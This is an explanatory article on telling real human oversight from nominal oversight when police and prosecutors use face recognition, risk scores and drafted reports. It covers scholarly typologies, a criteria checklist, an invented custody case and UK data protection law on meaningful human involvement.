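# Human in the loop in police and prosecution decisions: telling a real human role from a nominal one

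## What a human in the loop is and where algorithms enter police and prosecution work

A human in the loop is a person who has to act before an algorithm's output about a case takes effect. Police officers and prosecutors now work with many such outputs, such as face matches from a database, scores for how likely someone is to offend, and draft reports. Laws and police policies usually leave the final decision to the officer or prosecutor. Critics say this person often just approves the software's output. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the decision.

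A detective in Florence, Kentucky, wanted to know who had presented a fraudulent check at a bank. Facial recognition software gave him a candidate match, meaning a face it returned as similar to the one in the image searched. He then had to decide whether to look for other evidence that the man had been at the bank, seek an arrest warrant, or drop the lead. Police arrested the man, Alain Vizcay Osorio, in 2024, and he went to jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been there. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Osorio's lawsuit accuses the detective of relying on the match alone. The detective denies wrongdoing, and in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit. The complaint also describes a department rule that a match is only a lead. If the allegations are true, Osorio went to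 jail even though a human was in the loop throughout and a written policy was in force.

### In, on and out of the loop

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines a human in the loop as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision". A human *on* the loop supervises the process as a whole and steps in when something looks wrong. When the human is *out of* the loop (some writers say "off"), the process runs without anyone. The Florence detective was in the loop. A supervisor who watches a street camera's alerts go out to patrols and can switch the system off is on the loop. If a camera network sent out speeding fines without anyone looking at the photographs, humans would be out of the loop.

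In-the-loop control is the strongest and slowest arrangement, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and it turns into rubber-stamping when caseloads are high. On-the-loop supervision keeps the speed but depends on supervisors staying alert, and their attention fades.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person must prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person must authorise the serious act, and to machine learning, where people's corrections help train the model. A detective with a candidate match has the first two roles, because he is supposed to catch the software's mistake and also to authorise the arrest. He can authorise the arrest without trying to catch a mistake.

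People in the loop can have very different amounts of influence. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) define these differences using the theory of computation, treating the whole process as a program that includes questions to a human. A question is a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs, not counting the option of stopping the program. If the process contains questions but no real queries, the human's role is "trivial monitoring". If it has exactly one real query, at the end, and the human's answer is the output, the role is "endpoint action". If it has several, with no limit fixed beforehand, the role is "involved interaction". With a route planner, for example, a driver who can only accept or reject a single route is doing trivial monitoring, one who picks from several routes is performing an endpoint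 action, and one who works out the trip with the machine from the start has an involved interaction.

In police work, an officer might see one face and answer yes or no, an examiner might pick from a gallery of faces, or an investigator might go back and forth with the system, using new images and new questions. Even the yes-or-no role matters, because a "no" may keep the person whose face it is out of a cell. Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a process can be a crucial safety role, but they worry that a human who can do nothing else may be especially prone to tire, trust the machine too much, or lack the courage to stop the process.

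### From patrol to charge

In *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales*, Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues (2025) divide the criminal justice system into eight stages, the first four of which run from community policing to the decision to charge. They sort tools into those that analyse information (for example, by matching a face or transcribing a recording), those that combine it into a prediction, and those that generate something new from a prompt. Their map draws on public sources and 16 interviews. They say it is incomplete, but it is still a good guide to where an officer or prosecutor is likely to encounter an algorithm.

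Algorithms first enter police work before anyone has reported a crime, through forecasts that estimate where offences will happen. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), a survey of UK systems, lists one that predicted burglaries street by street for West Yorkshire Police and another that predicted daily hotspots for the Metropolitan Police in London. Some of the systems it lists may no longer be in use. Commanders decide where to send patrols, and the officer on the street decides whom to stop. The officer has discretion, which is the freedom the law leaves to act or not to act. But to stop a particular person, an officer generally needs reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that point to that person, and a forecast about a street does not provide them. People who live in the forecast areas have more contact with the police, whether or not they have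 done anything.

Some forecasts are about people rather than places. In September 2026, Techdirt, a technology blog, relayed a 404 Media report that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then pull drivers over without suspecting them of any specific crime. The local officer formally decides on the stop but has not seen most of the information behind it.

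Live facial recognition compares the faces passing a camera with a watchlist. As of March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used it, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. When there is a live alert, an officer has less time to think and decides whether to approach the person, who may then have to account for themselves in public.

The software gives each comparison a similarity score and raises an alert when the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. How far an officer can trust an alert depends on that threshold. Raising it reduces false positives (alerts on the wrong person) but adds false negatives (wanted people who walk past unnoticed). Suppose 100,000 people pass the camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. If the software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the others, it raises nine correct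 alerts and about ten wrong ones. An officer who believes every alert will be wrong slightly more often than right, even though the software erred on only a tiny share of faces.

When someone reports a crime, the police must decide whether to investigate it, and the victim has the most to lose from a mistake. For minor assaults and public order offences, Kent Police built a tool that predicts whether a case is solvable. According to *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools*, the user answers eight questions, and the tool recommends investigating further, closing the case pending new evidence, or sending it to a supervisor.

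During an investigation, UK forces can search for candidate matches by comparing an image from CCTV or a phone with more than 16.5 million facial records in the Police National Database. The software lists the most similar images, an operator verifies any match, and an investigating officer follows it up. The list will include somebody even when the offender is not in the database, unless a threshold excludes weak matches. The similarity score is also easy to misread. In a Florida case, the system returned a man as a "93% match". *AI Facial Recognition Technology Under Scrutiny in Florida Lawsuit* explains that such a figure measures how similar two mathematical templates are, not the probability that the police have the right man.

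In the United States, a detective who wants a warrant must show probable cause, as the Fourth Amendment requires (Luckett, 2025). Roughly, the facts known to the police must make it fairly probable that this person committed the offence. Under a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), facial recognition does not by itself establish probable cause, and officers also need corroboration, which is evidence obtained independently of the algorithm that supports or refutes its output. In England and Wales, officers make most arrests without a warrant, on reasonable grounds for suspicion, so usually no judge reviews a facial recognition match before the arrest. A person arrested by mistake is handcuffed and often held for a night or more. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen recent wrongful arrests linked to the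 technology.

Investigators also receive messages, photographs and recordings that software has picked out of a seized phone or computer as worth reviewing. In *Human(s) in the loop(s)*, Brandner and Louban (2024) use interviews with German police to follow this material from the investigator who seizes the device to the forensic analysts, back to the investigator and on to the public prosecutor. They prefer the plural, "humans in the loops". It is hard to say which of these people could oversee the software, because the investigators often do not know how it works and the analysts may not know enough about the case to see what matters. If a translation tool misreads slang, an innocent message can enter the file as an incriminating one, and the suspect may learn of it only much later.

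Risk scores can appear at several points. They are numbers or bands that estimate how likely a person is to offend, be harmed or miss court. Avon and Somerset Police have scored offenders from 0 to 100 by combining the likelihood of a new offence with the harm it would do. Officers may use such scores to decide whom to watch, whom to protect or whom to offer an alternative to prosecution, as with HART in Durham and VioGén in Spain. Someone also has to set the thresholds, such as where "medium" ends and "high" begins.

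Algorithms also draft police reports. Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, sells Draft One, which turns the camera's audio into a report. Techdirt, which is hostile to the product, quotes Axon's chief executive as hoping to free up a quarter of an officer's time. The officer remains responsible for the report, and prosecutors and defence lawyers will read it as the officer's own account.

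The last stage is the decision to charge. In England and Wales the police charge less serious offences themselves, and the Crown Prosecution Service decides on the more serious ones. According to Taka and colleagues, its prosecutors must have enough admissible and reliable evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, and a prosecution must be in the public interest. American prosecutors have wide discretion over whether to charge at all. In 2022 the UK survey found no algorithmic aids in the Crown Prosecution Service's charging decisions. Wroblewski (2026), in *AI in Criminal Justice*, describes American prosecutors who rely on AI software to manage discovery (the handing over of evidence to the defence) and to support charging decisions. A prosecutor without such software may still be relying on algorithmic output, because the match, the sifted messages and the drafted report are already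 in the file. A charge can lead to detention before trial, and it harms the defendant even if the case later collapses.

### Why institutions promise a human decision-maker

The most obvious reason to keep a human in the loop is accuracy. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, says that a person working with a narrow tool brings context the model lacks, awareness of the tool's strengths and weaknesses, and professional judgement. For example, a detective can phone a suspect's employer and ask who was on shift.

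Another reason is that people are owed a decision about themselves as individuals. A risk score reflects what happened with other people who had similar records, while the officer is supposed to look at this particular person. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, cites an old rule of American administrative law that the one who hears must be the one who decides. It adds that litigants deserve to plead their case to somebody who can feel what a prison stay would be like. The review is about courts, and its argument is somewhat weaker earlier in a case, because nobody holds a hearing before an arrest and the detective may never have spoken to the suspect.

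A person can also be held accountable for a decision. Osorio could sue a detective, and a defence lawyer can cross-examine one. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* reports this as a common argument for putting a human between the machine and its effects, but questions it.

Police forces also need the public to accept the technology as legitimate. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (ICO, 2026) summarises research for the UK's data protection regulator in which 53% of people put accuracy among the things that matter most when police use of facial recognition is regulated, 35% named officer training, and 33% named protection against bias. People seem to want a competent officer, since these three priorities include training but not the mere presence of an officer.

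Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles for a human in the loop, including correcting errors, protecting dignity, taking responsibility and slowing things down, and they urge regulators to state which one they want. This is good advice for police work because the roles have different requirements. An officer who is there to correct a face match needs time and skill at comparing faces, while one who is there to hear the suspect's side has to meet the suspect. A single overworked detective may be given both roles without the time, skill or contact with the suspect that they require.

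### What the promise leaves open

After tests found bias in a face-matching algorithm, the official *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* recorded that policing "is confident that established training, processes and operational practices protect the public" from this bias. This may be true, and officials have asked the police inspectorate to look into it. But the statement only describes safeguards as being in place. It doesn't show how often an operator or officer rejects a match, or how often those rejections are correct.

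An override is a decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation, and nearly every policy allows for one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that this bias can take hold even where a person keeps formal authority. The right to override may therefore exist but hardly ever be used. Sometimes the instructions also favour the machine's output. Tech Policy Press' *ICE's Reckless Reliance on Facial Recognition Puts Us All in Danger* cites a congressman's account that US immigration officers, the humans in that loop, may disregard a birth certificate if the face recognition app identifies the person as an alien.

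Machine-drafted text makes the difficulty worse. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that to find a mistake in a machine's analysis, the reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out independently, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. The objection seems strongest for summaries of long files, but an officer who was at the scene can check a short report against memory, at least if they read it the same day.

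A human role is nominal when a person formally decides but has no practical influence on the outcome. It is real when the person has the authority, information, time and competence to reach a different outcome, and does so when the case calls for it.

Evidence on which of the two roles people occupy is uneven, and many of the best studies concern judges. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who use risk scores, finds effects that are "at most, very modest". The first randomised trial in the field, with a sample of 1,891, found no effect, and the review finds no sign in the available studies that judges rely too heavily on the scores. These findings are mildly reassuring about judges, but they should not be assumed to hold for detectives. A judge typically hears from both sides in open court, and the score concerns future conduct, which nobody can check at the time of the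 decision. A detective works before any opponent has appeared, often in a hurry, and the review notes that workload affects how people respond to such aids. But a face match is a claim about the past, so the detective can test it, for example by checking whether Osorio was at the bank.

Prosecutors resemble judges more than police do, since they are lawyers who apply a legal test to a written file. But the police assemble the file, and a prosecutor may not know which parts of it came from an algorithm. The studies of judges are still useful for both professions because they show how to measure a person's response to a score. The size of the effect, and perhaps its direction, could be quite different in a police station.

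## How to tell a real human role from a nominal one

### Being in the loop and appearing to be

A nominal human role looks much like a real one from the outside, because in both cases the suspect deals with an officer who signs the form. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) therefore ask separately whether a human is in the loop of a decision system and whether one appears to be. They name the four possible combinations as follows.

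| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be in the loop** | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
| **No human appears to be in the loop** | Faux automation | Full automation |

They define being in the loop as having some meaningful influence over particular cases, not just taking part. The power to move a case up the queue is enough. By this definition, an officer who formally decides but cannot change anything is not in the loop and belongs in the top right-hand cell.

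An ordinary court hearing is an example of manifest humanity because a judge visibly makes the decision. They think full automation may be acceptable when the stakes are low and the task is rote. In faux automation, people do work that a machine appears to do. For example, a food delivery robot on the UC Berkeley campus seemed to drive itself, but workers in Colombia sent it directions every five to ten seconds.

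In design, a skeuomorph is a feature that an object keeps after the feature has lost its function, like the shutter click on a phone camera that has no shutter. Skeuomorphic humanity includes chatbots that pass for people, but the version that matters in policing is a real official who has no power to depart from the script. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a clerk at a motor vehicle office who turns a driver away because the proof of insurance is on a phone rather than on paper. The driver argues because there is a person to argue with, and the clerk replies that the rules allow no exceptions. A police equivalent would be a call handler who can tell a burglary victim that the force has closed her case, and read out the software's result, but cannot reopen the case.

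There can be decent reasons for having a person deliver an automated decision. Many people think a doctor should deliver a terminal prognosis in person, however the hospital arrived at it, and the same is probably true of telling a victim that nobody will face charges. But an institution that wants the public to accept an automated decision also has a worse reason to have a person present it, whether or not that person can change it. A study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, which Crootof and colleagues cite, found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved in them.

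Brennan-Marquez and colleagues name two harms of a nominal human role. First, people cannot contest the decision properly, because they make their case to someone who cannot change it. A suspect may spend twenty minutes trying to persuade a powerless officer and never think to ask what data the software used. Second, the public cannot judge the automation, because it doesn't know the automation exists. If voters believe that officers are making the decisions, they will blame bad results on the officers and perhaps pay for more training, when the fault lies in a threshold that somebody set two years earlier. Voters also never get to decide whether they want software making these decisions.

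As its inventors acknowledge, the table turns matters of degree into a yes or a no. A human can have more or less discretion, and onlookers can see that a human is there but misjudge what the human does. Most police arrangements are probably somewhere in between. The officer can depart from the output in principle, but whether this ever happens depends on the supervising sergeant, the shift and the screen design.

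### Saying first what the human is for

A police force cannot check whether a reviewer is doing the job until it has defined the job. This is the main reason Crootof and colleagues want rule-makers to choose among their nine roles before putting anyone in the loop.

In a *corrective* role, the person fixes the algorithm's mistakes. An examiner might reject a candidate match because the ears are wrong, and an officer might disregard a risk score based on someone else's arrest. This role also includes correcting bias, such as when a force asks examiners to take special care with Black women's faces because the software makes more mistakes on them. In a *resilience* role, the person takes over when the system breaks down, as control room staff do when they go back to sending out patrols by hand. In a *justificatory* role, the person gives reasons for the decision, as a prosecutor does when explaining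 to a victim why there will be no charge. In a *dignitary* role, the person treats whoever is affected as a person, as a custody sergeant does by hearing a detainee out before deciding. In an *accountability* role, the person answers for the decision, whether or not that is fair.

The remaining four roles have less to do with the quality of the decision. A person in a *stand-in* role is there to show that the authorities have done something about the risks of automation, as when a police force requires an extra signature on a form after a scandal. A person in a *friction* role slows the process down. If an officer has to approve every face search individually, the force will run fewer of them. A *warm body* role protects somebody's job, and has no obvious example in police decisions. A person in an *interface* role connects the system to the public, like the front-desk officer who types in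 a victim's answers and reads out the result.

Crootof and colleagues point out that someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who justifies a decision must understand how the system reached it but need not be able to change it. Someone who is there only to take the blame needs no powers at all. So the front-desk officer is doing an honest job as an interface, and the role becomes a sham only when the force describes that officer as the one who decides. But a person facing arrest or a night in a cell needs more than an interface; they need somebody who can correct a mistake. A hearing before an officer who cannot act on what they hear also seems to show little respect for the person's dignity.

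Crootof and colleagues consider a regulator that wants a human in the loop to prevent false arrests after face searches, though they don't endorse this as the right policy. The human's role here is mainly to correct errors. The regulator should therefore require software that meets a minimum standard of accuracy and has been tested to see whether humans can intervene successfully. The regulator should also decide who the reviewers are, how they are trained, how much independence and job security they have, and how they can review the system's performance. Even if all this works, Crootof and colleagues doubt that correcting errors would make the police more accountable or address the heavy surveillance of Black communities.

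Rule-makers who skip these steps tend to fall into what Crootof and colleagues call the "MABA-MABA trap", which is to assume that a person and a machine working together will have the strengths of both. The letters stand for "men are better at" and "machines are better at", and come from lists that engineers have used to divide tasks between people and equipment since 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts drew one up for air traffic control. Machines are fast and consistent, and people understand context, but the machine's speed leaves the person no time to think about context, the person's prejudices undo the machine's consistency, and people who no longer practise a skill lose it.

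A naval accident shows how oddly people and automated systems can interact. In 2017 the captain of the American destroyer USS *John McCain* distrusted a faulty new navigation system and ran it in manual mode. He didn't know that manual mode removed safeguards and let sailors at different stations transfer the steering without realising it. The ship collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The captain had taken back control from the machine, as a human in the loop is supposed to do, but nobody had made it safe to do so.

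Adding people can still help. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system that accused benefit claimants of fraud without any human involvement, and a later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong. Accusations that a human had reviewed were wrong less often, but still 44% of the time. The reviewers may also have had easier cases, which could explain some of the difference.

### What regulators and scholars look for

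Europe's data protection authorities had to distinguish real from nominal human roles early, because their law puts special limits on decisions that no human really takes. In February 2018 their joint body, then called the Article 29 Working Party, published guidelines that have been quoted by Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, among others. Under these guidelines, human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and must come from someone with the "authority and competence to change the decision". The limits still hold if someone routinely applies the machine's decisions without actually influencing the result.

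To apply this short test, a police force can establish the person's authority and competence in advance with a job description and a training record, but it has to look at the cases to find out whether the person actually influences what happens in them. A force that wants a quick answer will be tempted to check only the job description.

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses "quasi-automation" to describe systems that are in effect automatic and include a human as a rubber stamp. One of his cases is a police search at the border. Software combines airline booking records with other data, such as social media posts, to estimate how likely each passenger is to belong to some group of criminals. An officer then decides whom to search. In theory the officer can ignore the software. But Wagner cites a figure from the EU's border agency that European border guards have on average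 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and he doubts that anyone gets much longer to consider the software's estimate. Officers also have another reason to carry out the search, because the police use the results to test and adjust the software even when a search finds nothing.

Wagner's evidence that officers follow every tip is weak, since it rests partly on conversations with people who know the field. But the pressures he describes are easy to recognise, and he turns them into seven criteria. A role is more likely to be quasi-automated if the person has little time, is poorly qualified for the task, carries a lot of legal liability, gets little support, or has to adapt to the system instead of the system being adapted to them. The person also needs all the relevant information and the authority to change the decision, and should "actually do so on a regular basis".

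The criterion about support is easy to overlook. Wagner has in mind the moderators who look at disturbing images for social media companies, a few seconds at a time. Police officers who review what software has picked out from a seized phone may see similar images, and a reviewer who can hardly bear to look at them will not check them closely.

In *Technology Rules?* (2022), the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee reported that people using these technologies in the British justice system sometimes failed to engage properly with the output. Rules about authority would not fix this, since an officer can have every power that Wagner asks for and not use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, likewise treats adding a human to the process as insufficient by itself (EDPS, 2025).

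The most practical work comes from the Netherlands. In the consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, sets out questions for people who design or carry out human review, under both the EU's general data protection law and its separate law for the police. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the guidance requires assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs and has four parts, which cover people, technology and its design, the process around the decision, and governance, much as in the draft.

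### A checklist

Together, these sources give seven things to look for. The table's examples of nominal versions are invented, but plausible in a large organisation.

| Criterion | What to ask | What a nominal version looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can this person reach a different outcome in this case, in practice? | The policy permits an override, but the software has no button for it, or it needs a signature from someone who has gone home. |
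| Information beyond the output | Does the person have, or can they get, facts that the algorithm did not use? | The officer sees a score, a colour and a name. |
| Time | At the actual caseload, can the person look into the case before deciding? | A target for the shift leaves two minutes for each file. |
| Competence | Could the person decide without the tool, and do they know how it goes wrong? | The training covers how to log in and where to click. |
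| Freedom from penalty for disagreeing | Is it as safe to depart from the output as to follow it? | An officer who overrides the tool and turns out to be wrong faces an inquiry. One who follows it and turns out to be wrong does not. |
| Reasons given | Does the person explain the decision by the facts of this case? | The officer picks "agree with assessment" from a menu. |
| Effect on outcomes | Do results change in the cases where the tool is wrong? | Nobody has checked, or the reviewers have never changed anything. |

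The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says its questions are not a checklist, because not all of them fit every process. It would also be a mistake to judge a human role by counting how many of the seven criteria here it meets. A reviewer without authority has a nominal role even if the other six are met. The same is nearly true of a reviewer who has only the output, since they can only choose whether to trust it. Time and competence are matters of degree. The last criterion differs from the rest because it is the evidence that the others have worked.

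Humans can most often contribute information that the algorithm lacks. The Dutch authority gives the example of an algorithm that treats an empty address field as suspicious, when the field is empty because the person has a protected address. That person could easily be a victim of domestic abuse, and a police officer who can consult other sources would find out quickly. The officer must also be free to take the new information into account. In another of the authority's examples, a manager sees at once that an alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but has never learned how to change anything in the system.

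The order in which facts appear also matters. People tend to give too much weight to what they see first, which psychologists call anchoring, so a label such as "potential fraudster" at the top of the page will affect how the assessor reads everything below it. The Dutch authority notes that showing a score in red can have a similar effect, because red suggests guilt even if it only means that the score is above a threshold. One remedy it proposes is to have the assessor make some decisions before seeing the algorithm's output and then compare the two. Researchers call this kind of design cognitive forcing, because it makes people think before they can rely on the algorithm.

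Competence is hard to ensure because checking an algorithm can be more difficult than making the decision. A detective may be very good at judging an alibi but not know what makes a face-matching system fail, such as a poor camera angle. A technician may understand the system but not know how to judge an alibi. Where no single person can know enough, the Dutch authority suggests a "team in the loop", in which those who decide the case work alongside people who understand the software. This sounds sensible for a murder inquiry, but a small police station at night is likely to have only one sergeant available, who needs to know at least the common ways in which the tool goes wrong.

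A penalty for disagreeing can make a role nominal without anyone intending it. Crootof and colleagues describe how many American states require doctors and pharmacists to consult an algorithm before they supply controlled drugs such as opioids. Its maker says the score is not meant to replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, so a cancer patient wrongly flagged as an addict may go without pain relief. Police officers face a similar imbalance with risk scores. If an officer releases someone rated as dangerous who then kills somebody, the press will probably report the score, whereas the mistake of detaining someone who would have done no harm is unlikely ever to be discovered.

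Forces often make this worse by requiring written reasons only from officers who override the algorithm. The rule is meant to discourage overrides on a whim, but it also makes agreeing the quicker option at the end of a long shift. It would be better to ask for a few sentences whether the officer agrees or overrides. Written reasons don't prove that an officer thought about the case, because people are good at making up reasons afterwards, and an officer can learn to enter "I have considered all the circumstances" almost automatically. But an officer who hasn't looked at the case will find it hard to give a reason that mentions something the algorithm could not have taken into account.

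The Dutch authority warns that focusing on these details can hide a larger problem, which is that the decision itself is unethical or should not be made with an algorithm. For example, a border search that singles people out by religion would be unacceptable even if the officer had plenty of time to decide.

### One custody decision, two versions

In an invented case, the police have charged a man with assaulting his former partner. It is eleven at night, and the custody sergeant must decide whether to release him on bail with conditions or hold him until court opens in the morning. A risk tool estimates the chance that he will soon commit another violent offence, and puts him in the high band.

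In version A, the sergeant opens the record and sees a red banner reading "HIGH". The system has already ticked "detain". It doesn't show what the score is based on. She has nine other people in the cells, two of them drunk and one on suicide watch. Holding the man takes one click, while releasing him means writing a justification and waking an inspector. She remembers a colleague who released a high-risk prisoner last year and spent months under investigation after the man offended again. The prisoner tells her he could stay with his brother in another town. She types this into the comments box and clicks "detain", and the log records that a trained sergeant considered the case and made the decision.

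In version B, the sergeant, the prisoner and the score are the same, but a second sergeant looks after the other cells for half an hour, and the software hides the score until the first sergeant has entered a provisional decision with reasons. She reads the file and talks to the prisoner. She phones his brother, who lives forty miles away and is willing to take him in. A colleague speaks to the prisoner's former partner, who is frightened but says that he has never come to her new address. The sergeant provisionally decides on bail, on condition that he lives with his brother and stays away from his former partner. She then sees the score and the main factors behind it. One is an earlier arrest for wounding, but the file shows that the police had the wrong man and released him the next day. She keeps to her decision and explains it in four sentences. Releasing him takes no more signatures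 than holding him would, and the inspector later reviews a sample of both kinds of decision.

Nobody breaks a rule in version A. The sergeant has the training and the legal power to release the man. She knows the most useful fact in the case, that the brother has a spare room, but she has no time to confirm it and strong reasons not to try. Inspectors who checked only her powers and certificates would find the same human role in both versions.

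Version B does not guarantee the right answer. The man could break his conditions and attack his former partner the next day, and then the sergeant would have been wrong and the tool right. If her decision was reasonable given what she knew, she would also need protection from the kind of investigation her colleague went through. A real human role lets the facts of the case affect the decision, but it takes evidence from many cases to show whether the results are better overall.

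If the brother had not answered his phone in version B and the arrest for wounding had been genuine, the sergeant would have provisionally decided to hold the man, then found that the tool's result matched her decision. Her role would have been just as real, even though the man would have spent the night in the same cell as in version A.

### Whether frequent agreement shows rubber-stamping

This last variation is a problem for one of Wagner's criteria. Wagner writes that a human who regularly agrees with the machine and only very rarely disagrees probably has insufficient agency. But a good tool and a good officer will often agree, because both are often right. If the police buy a better tool, a conscientious officer will override it less, and by this criterion the officer's role would become more nominal.

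The agreement rate (the share of cases in which the human decision matches the tool's output) is, by itself, little evidence of whether a reviewer catches the tool's mistakes. Suppose a tool answers yes or no and is right in 95 cases out of 100, and three officers review the same 100 cases. Adams accepts every answer, so he agrees with the tool 100% of the time and lets all five mistakes through. Baker overrides only the five mistakes, so she agrees 95% of the time and makes no errors. Clarke overrides five cases at random, perhaps because his supervisor has told him to show some independence. He also agrees 95% of the time, but nearly all of his overrides replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so he almost doubles the number of errors, to an average of 9.5.

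So a target for overrides would be a bad idea, and a lack of overrides does not by itself show that the human role is nominal. An officer who reviews only 20 cases with this tool has about a 36% chance of never seeing a mistake, if the mistakes fall at random. But Wagner's criterion becomes much stronger as the number of cases grows. Over 200 cases, the chance that the tool made no mistakes is less than one in 10,000, so an officer who agreed with it every time has almost certainly approved some errors, about ten on average.

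This reasoning only works if somebody knows how often the tool is wrong. The police can often find that out for face matches, but much less easily for risk scores. If the sergeant holds the man overnight, nobody learns what he would have done at home. Even if she releases him and he behaves, a high score may still have been a fair estimate.

Having the officer make a provisional decision before seeing the score solves part of this problem. If the sergeant had already decided to detain, the tool did not cause her to agree with it. If she had decided on bail and then switched, a reviewer can ask why. The score may have drawn her attention to a conviction she had missed, which is a proper use of the tool. If she can cite only the word "high", she has probably deferred to it. An officer who switches every time her provisional decision differs from the tool's result has a nominal role, even if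 the two usually matched from the start.

According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025), the Dutch authority's draft uses the number of rejections as a starting point for further investigation and also proposes tests with deliberate errors. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also suggests adding random cases that the algorithm did not select, so that assessors cannot assume every case is suspicious. In police work, whether this is acceptable depends on what the review does to people. Adding random travellers to a list for border searches would mean searching people just to check the quality of the review. Adding a gallery that does not contain the suspect to a face examiner's workload takes a few minutes of the examiner's time, as long as somebody removes any false match before a detective acts on it.

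## What the law requires of the person who decides

A police force that hid the score until the custody sergeant had made a provisional decision, as in version B above, would be doing more than the law requires in the UK, the EU or the US. Most of the rules depend on whether a person who could change the decision took a real part in it. Some require less, and very few oblige a force to find out whether its officers ever catch a mistake.

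### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

Part 3 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* governs how police and prosecutors in the UK use personal data to investigate or prosecute crime. Its rules on automated decisions are in sections 50A to 50D, added by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. These sections came fully into force on 5 February 2026, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026*.

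British law distinguishes a real human role from a nominal one in section 50A, which treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. An officer can read the output, click and sign, and the decision may still be solely automated in law if her part in it made no difference.

The sections apply only to a "significant decision", meaning one with an adverse legal effect on the person or a similarly significant adverse effect. Decisions to arrest, charge or detain someone overnight clearly qualify. Closing a burglary case is less clearly a significant decision about the victim, who would probably have to argue that losing the investigation was as serious as an adverse legal effect.

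Parliament left "meaningful" undefined and gave only one instruction about it. Whoever applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, meaning automated processing that evaluates something about a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or movements. A risk score is profiling, so a sergeant who has little in front of her except a red banner has a weak claim to meaningful involvement. A candidate match arguably isn't profiling, since it concerns who somebody is rather than how they behave, but a court can also consider the rest of the officer's role under the words "among other things".

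The rules for decisions made without meaningful human involvement depend on the data used. Under section 50B, a force may not base a significant decision even partly on sensitive data without that involvement, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law requires or authorises the decision. Sensitive data includes biometric data used to identify someone and data about health or race. Suspects rarely consent to being matched, so in practice a face match needs a real human decision before an arrest, or a law that allows the arrest without one.

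For all other data, the 2025 Act lets police make significant decisions without a human, as long as they provide the four safeguards in section 50C. The original version of *Part 3 Law enforcement processing* (2018) banned such decisions unless a law required or authorised them. Under the safeguards, the force must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Section 50 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, as first passed, required written notice, gave the person a month to ask the force to look at the decision again, and gave the force a month to respond. The new sections contain no such deadlines, although a minister can add them.

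The safeguards in section 50C apply only where meaningful human involvement is missing, so a suspect whose case an officer has properly reviewed gets none of them. *How the UK public sector can avoid judicial review*, written by Pinsent Masons lawyers before the 2025 Act, explains that many organisations set up their AI to produce recommendations and have a human make the final decision because the data protection limits apply only when no human intervenes. The law therefore gives a police force a reason to put somebody in the loop whether or not that person does anything. If that person's role is nominal, the suspect was entitled to the safeguards all along, but has to discover that the role was nominal before claiming them.

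Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do 'technical' design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, argue that people should also be able to contest a recommendation that seriously harms them. This would remove much of a police force's incentive to present a tool's decision as only a recommendation, because the force would owe the suspect the same explanation either way.

### When the human comes afterwards

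A force can also drop all four safeguards when necessary for one of the reasons listed in section 50C, such as protecting national security or avoiding prejudice to the investigation of crime. It must then reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", with meaningful human involvement. The reviewer must again consider how much of the conclusion comes from profiling.

Suppose software automatically puts a man on a list of people to be stopped at ports, and he is stopped that same day. The police force doesn't tell him he is listed, because that would warn him. Three days later, an analyst reviews the entry and deletes it. The review prevents further stops but can't undo the first, and since nobody has to tell him about the decision, he is unlikely to complain that the review was slow.

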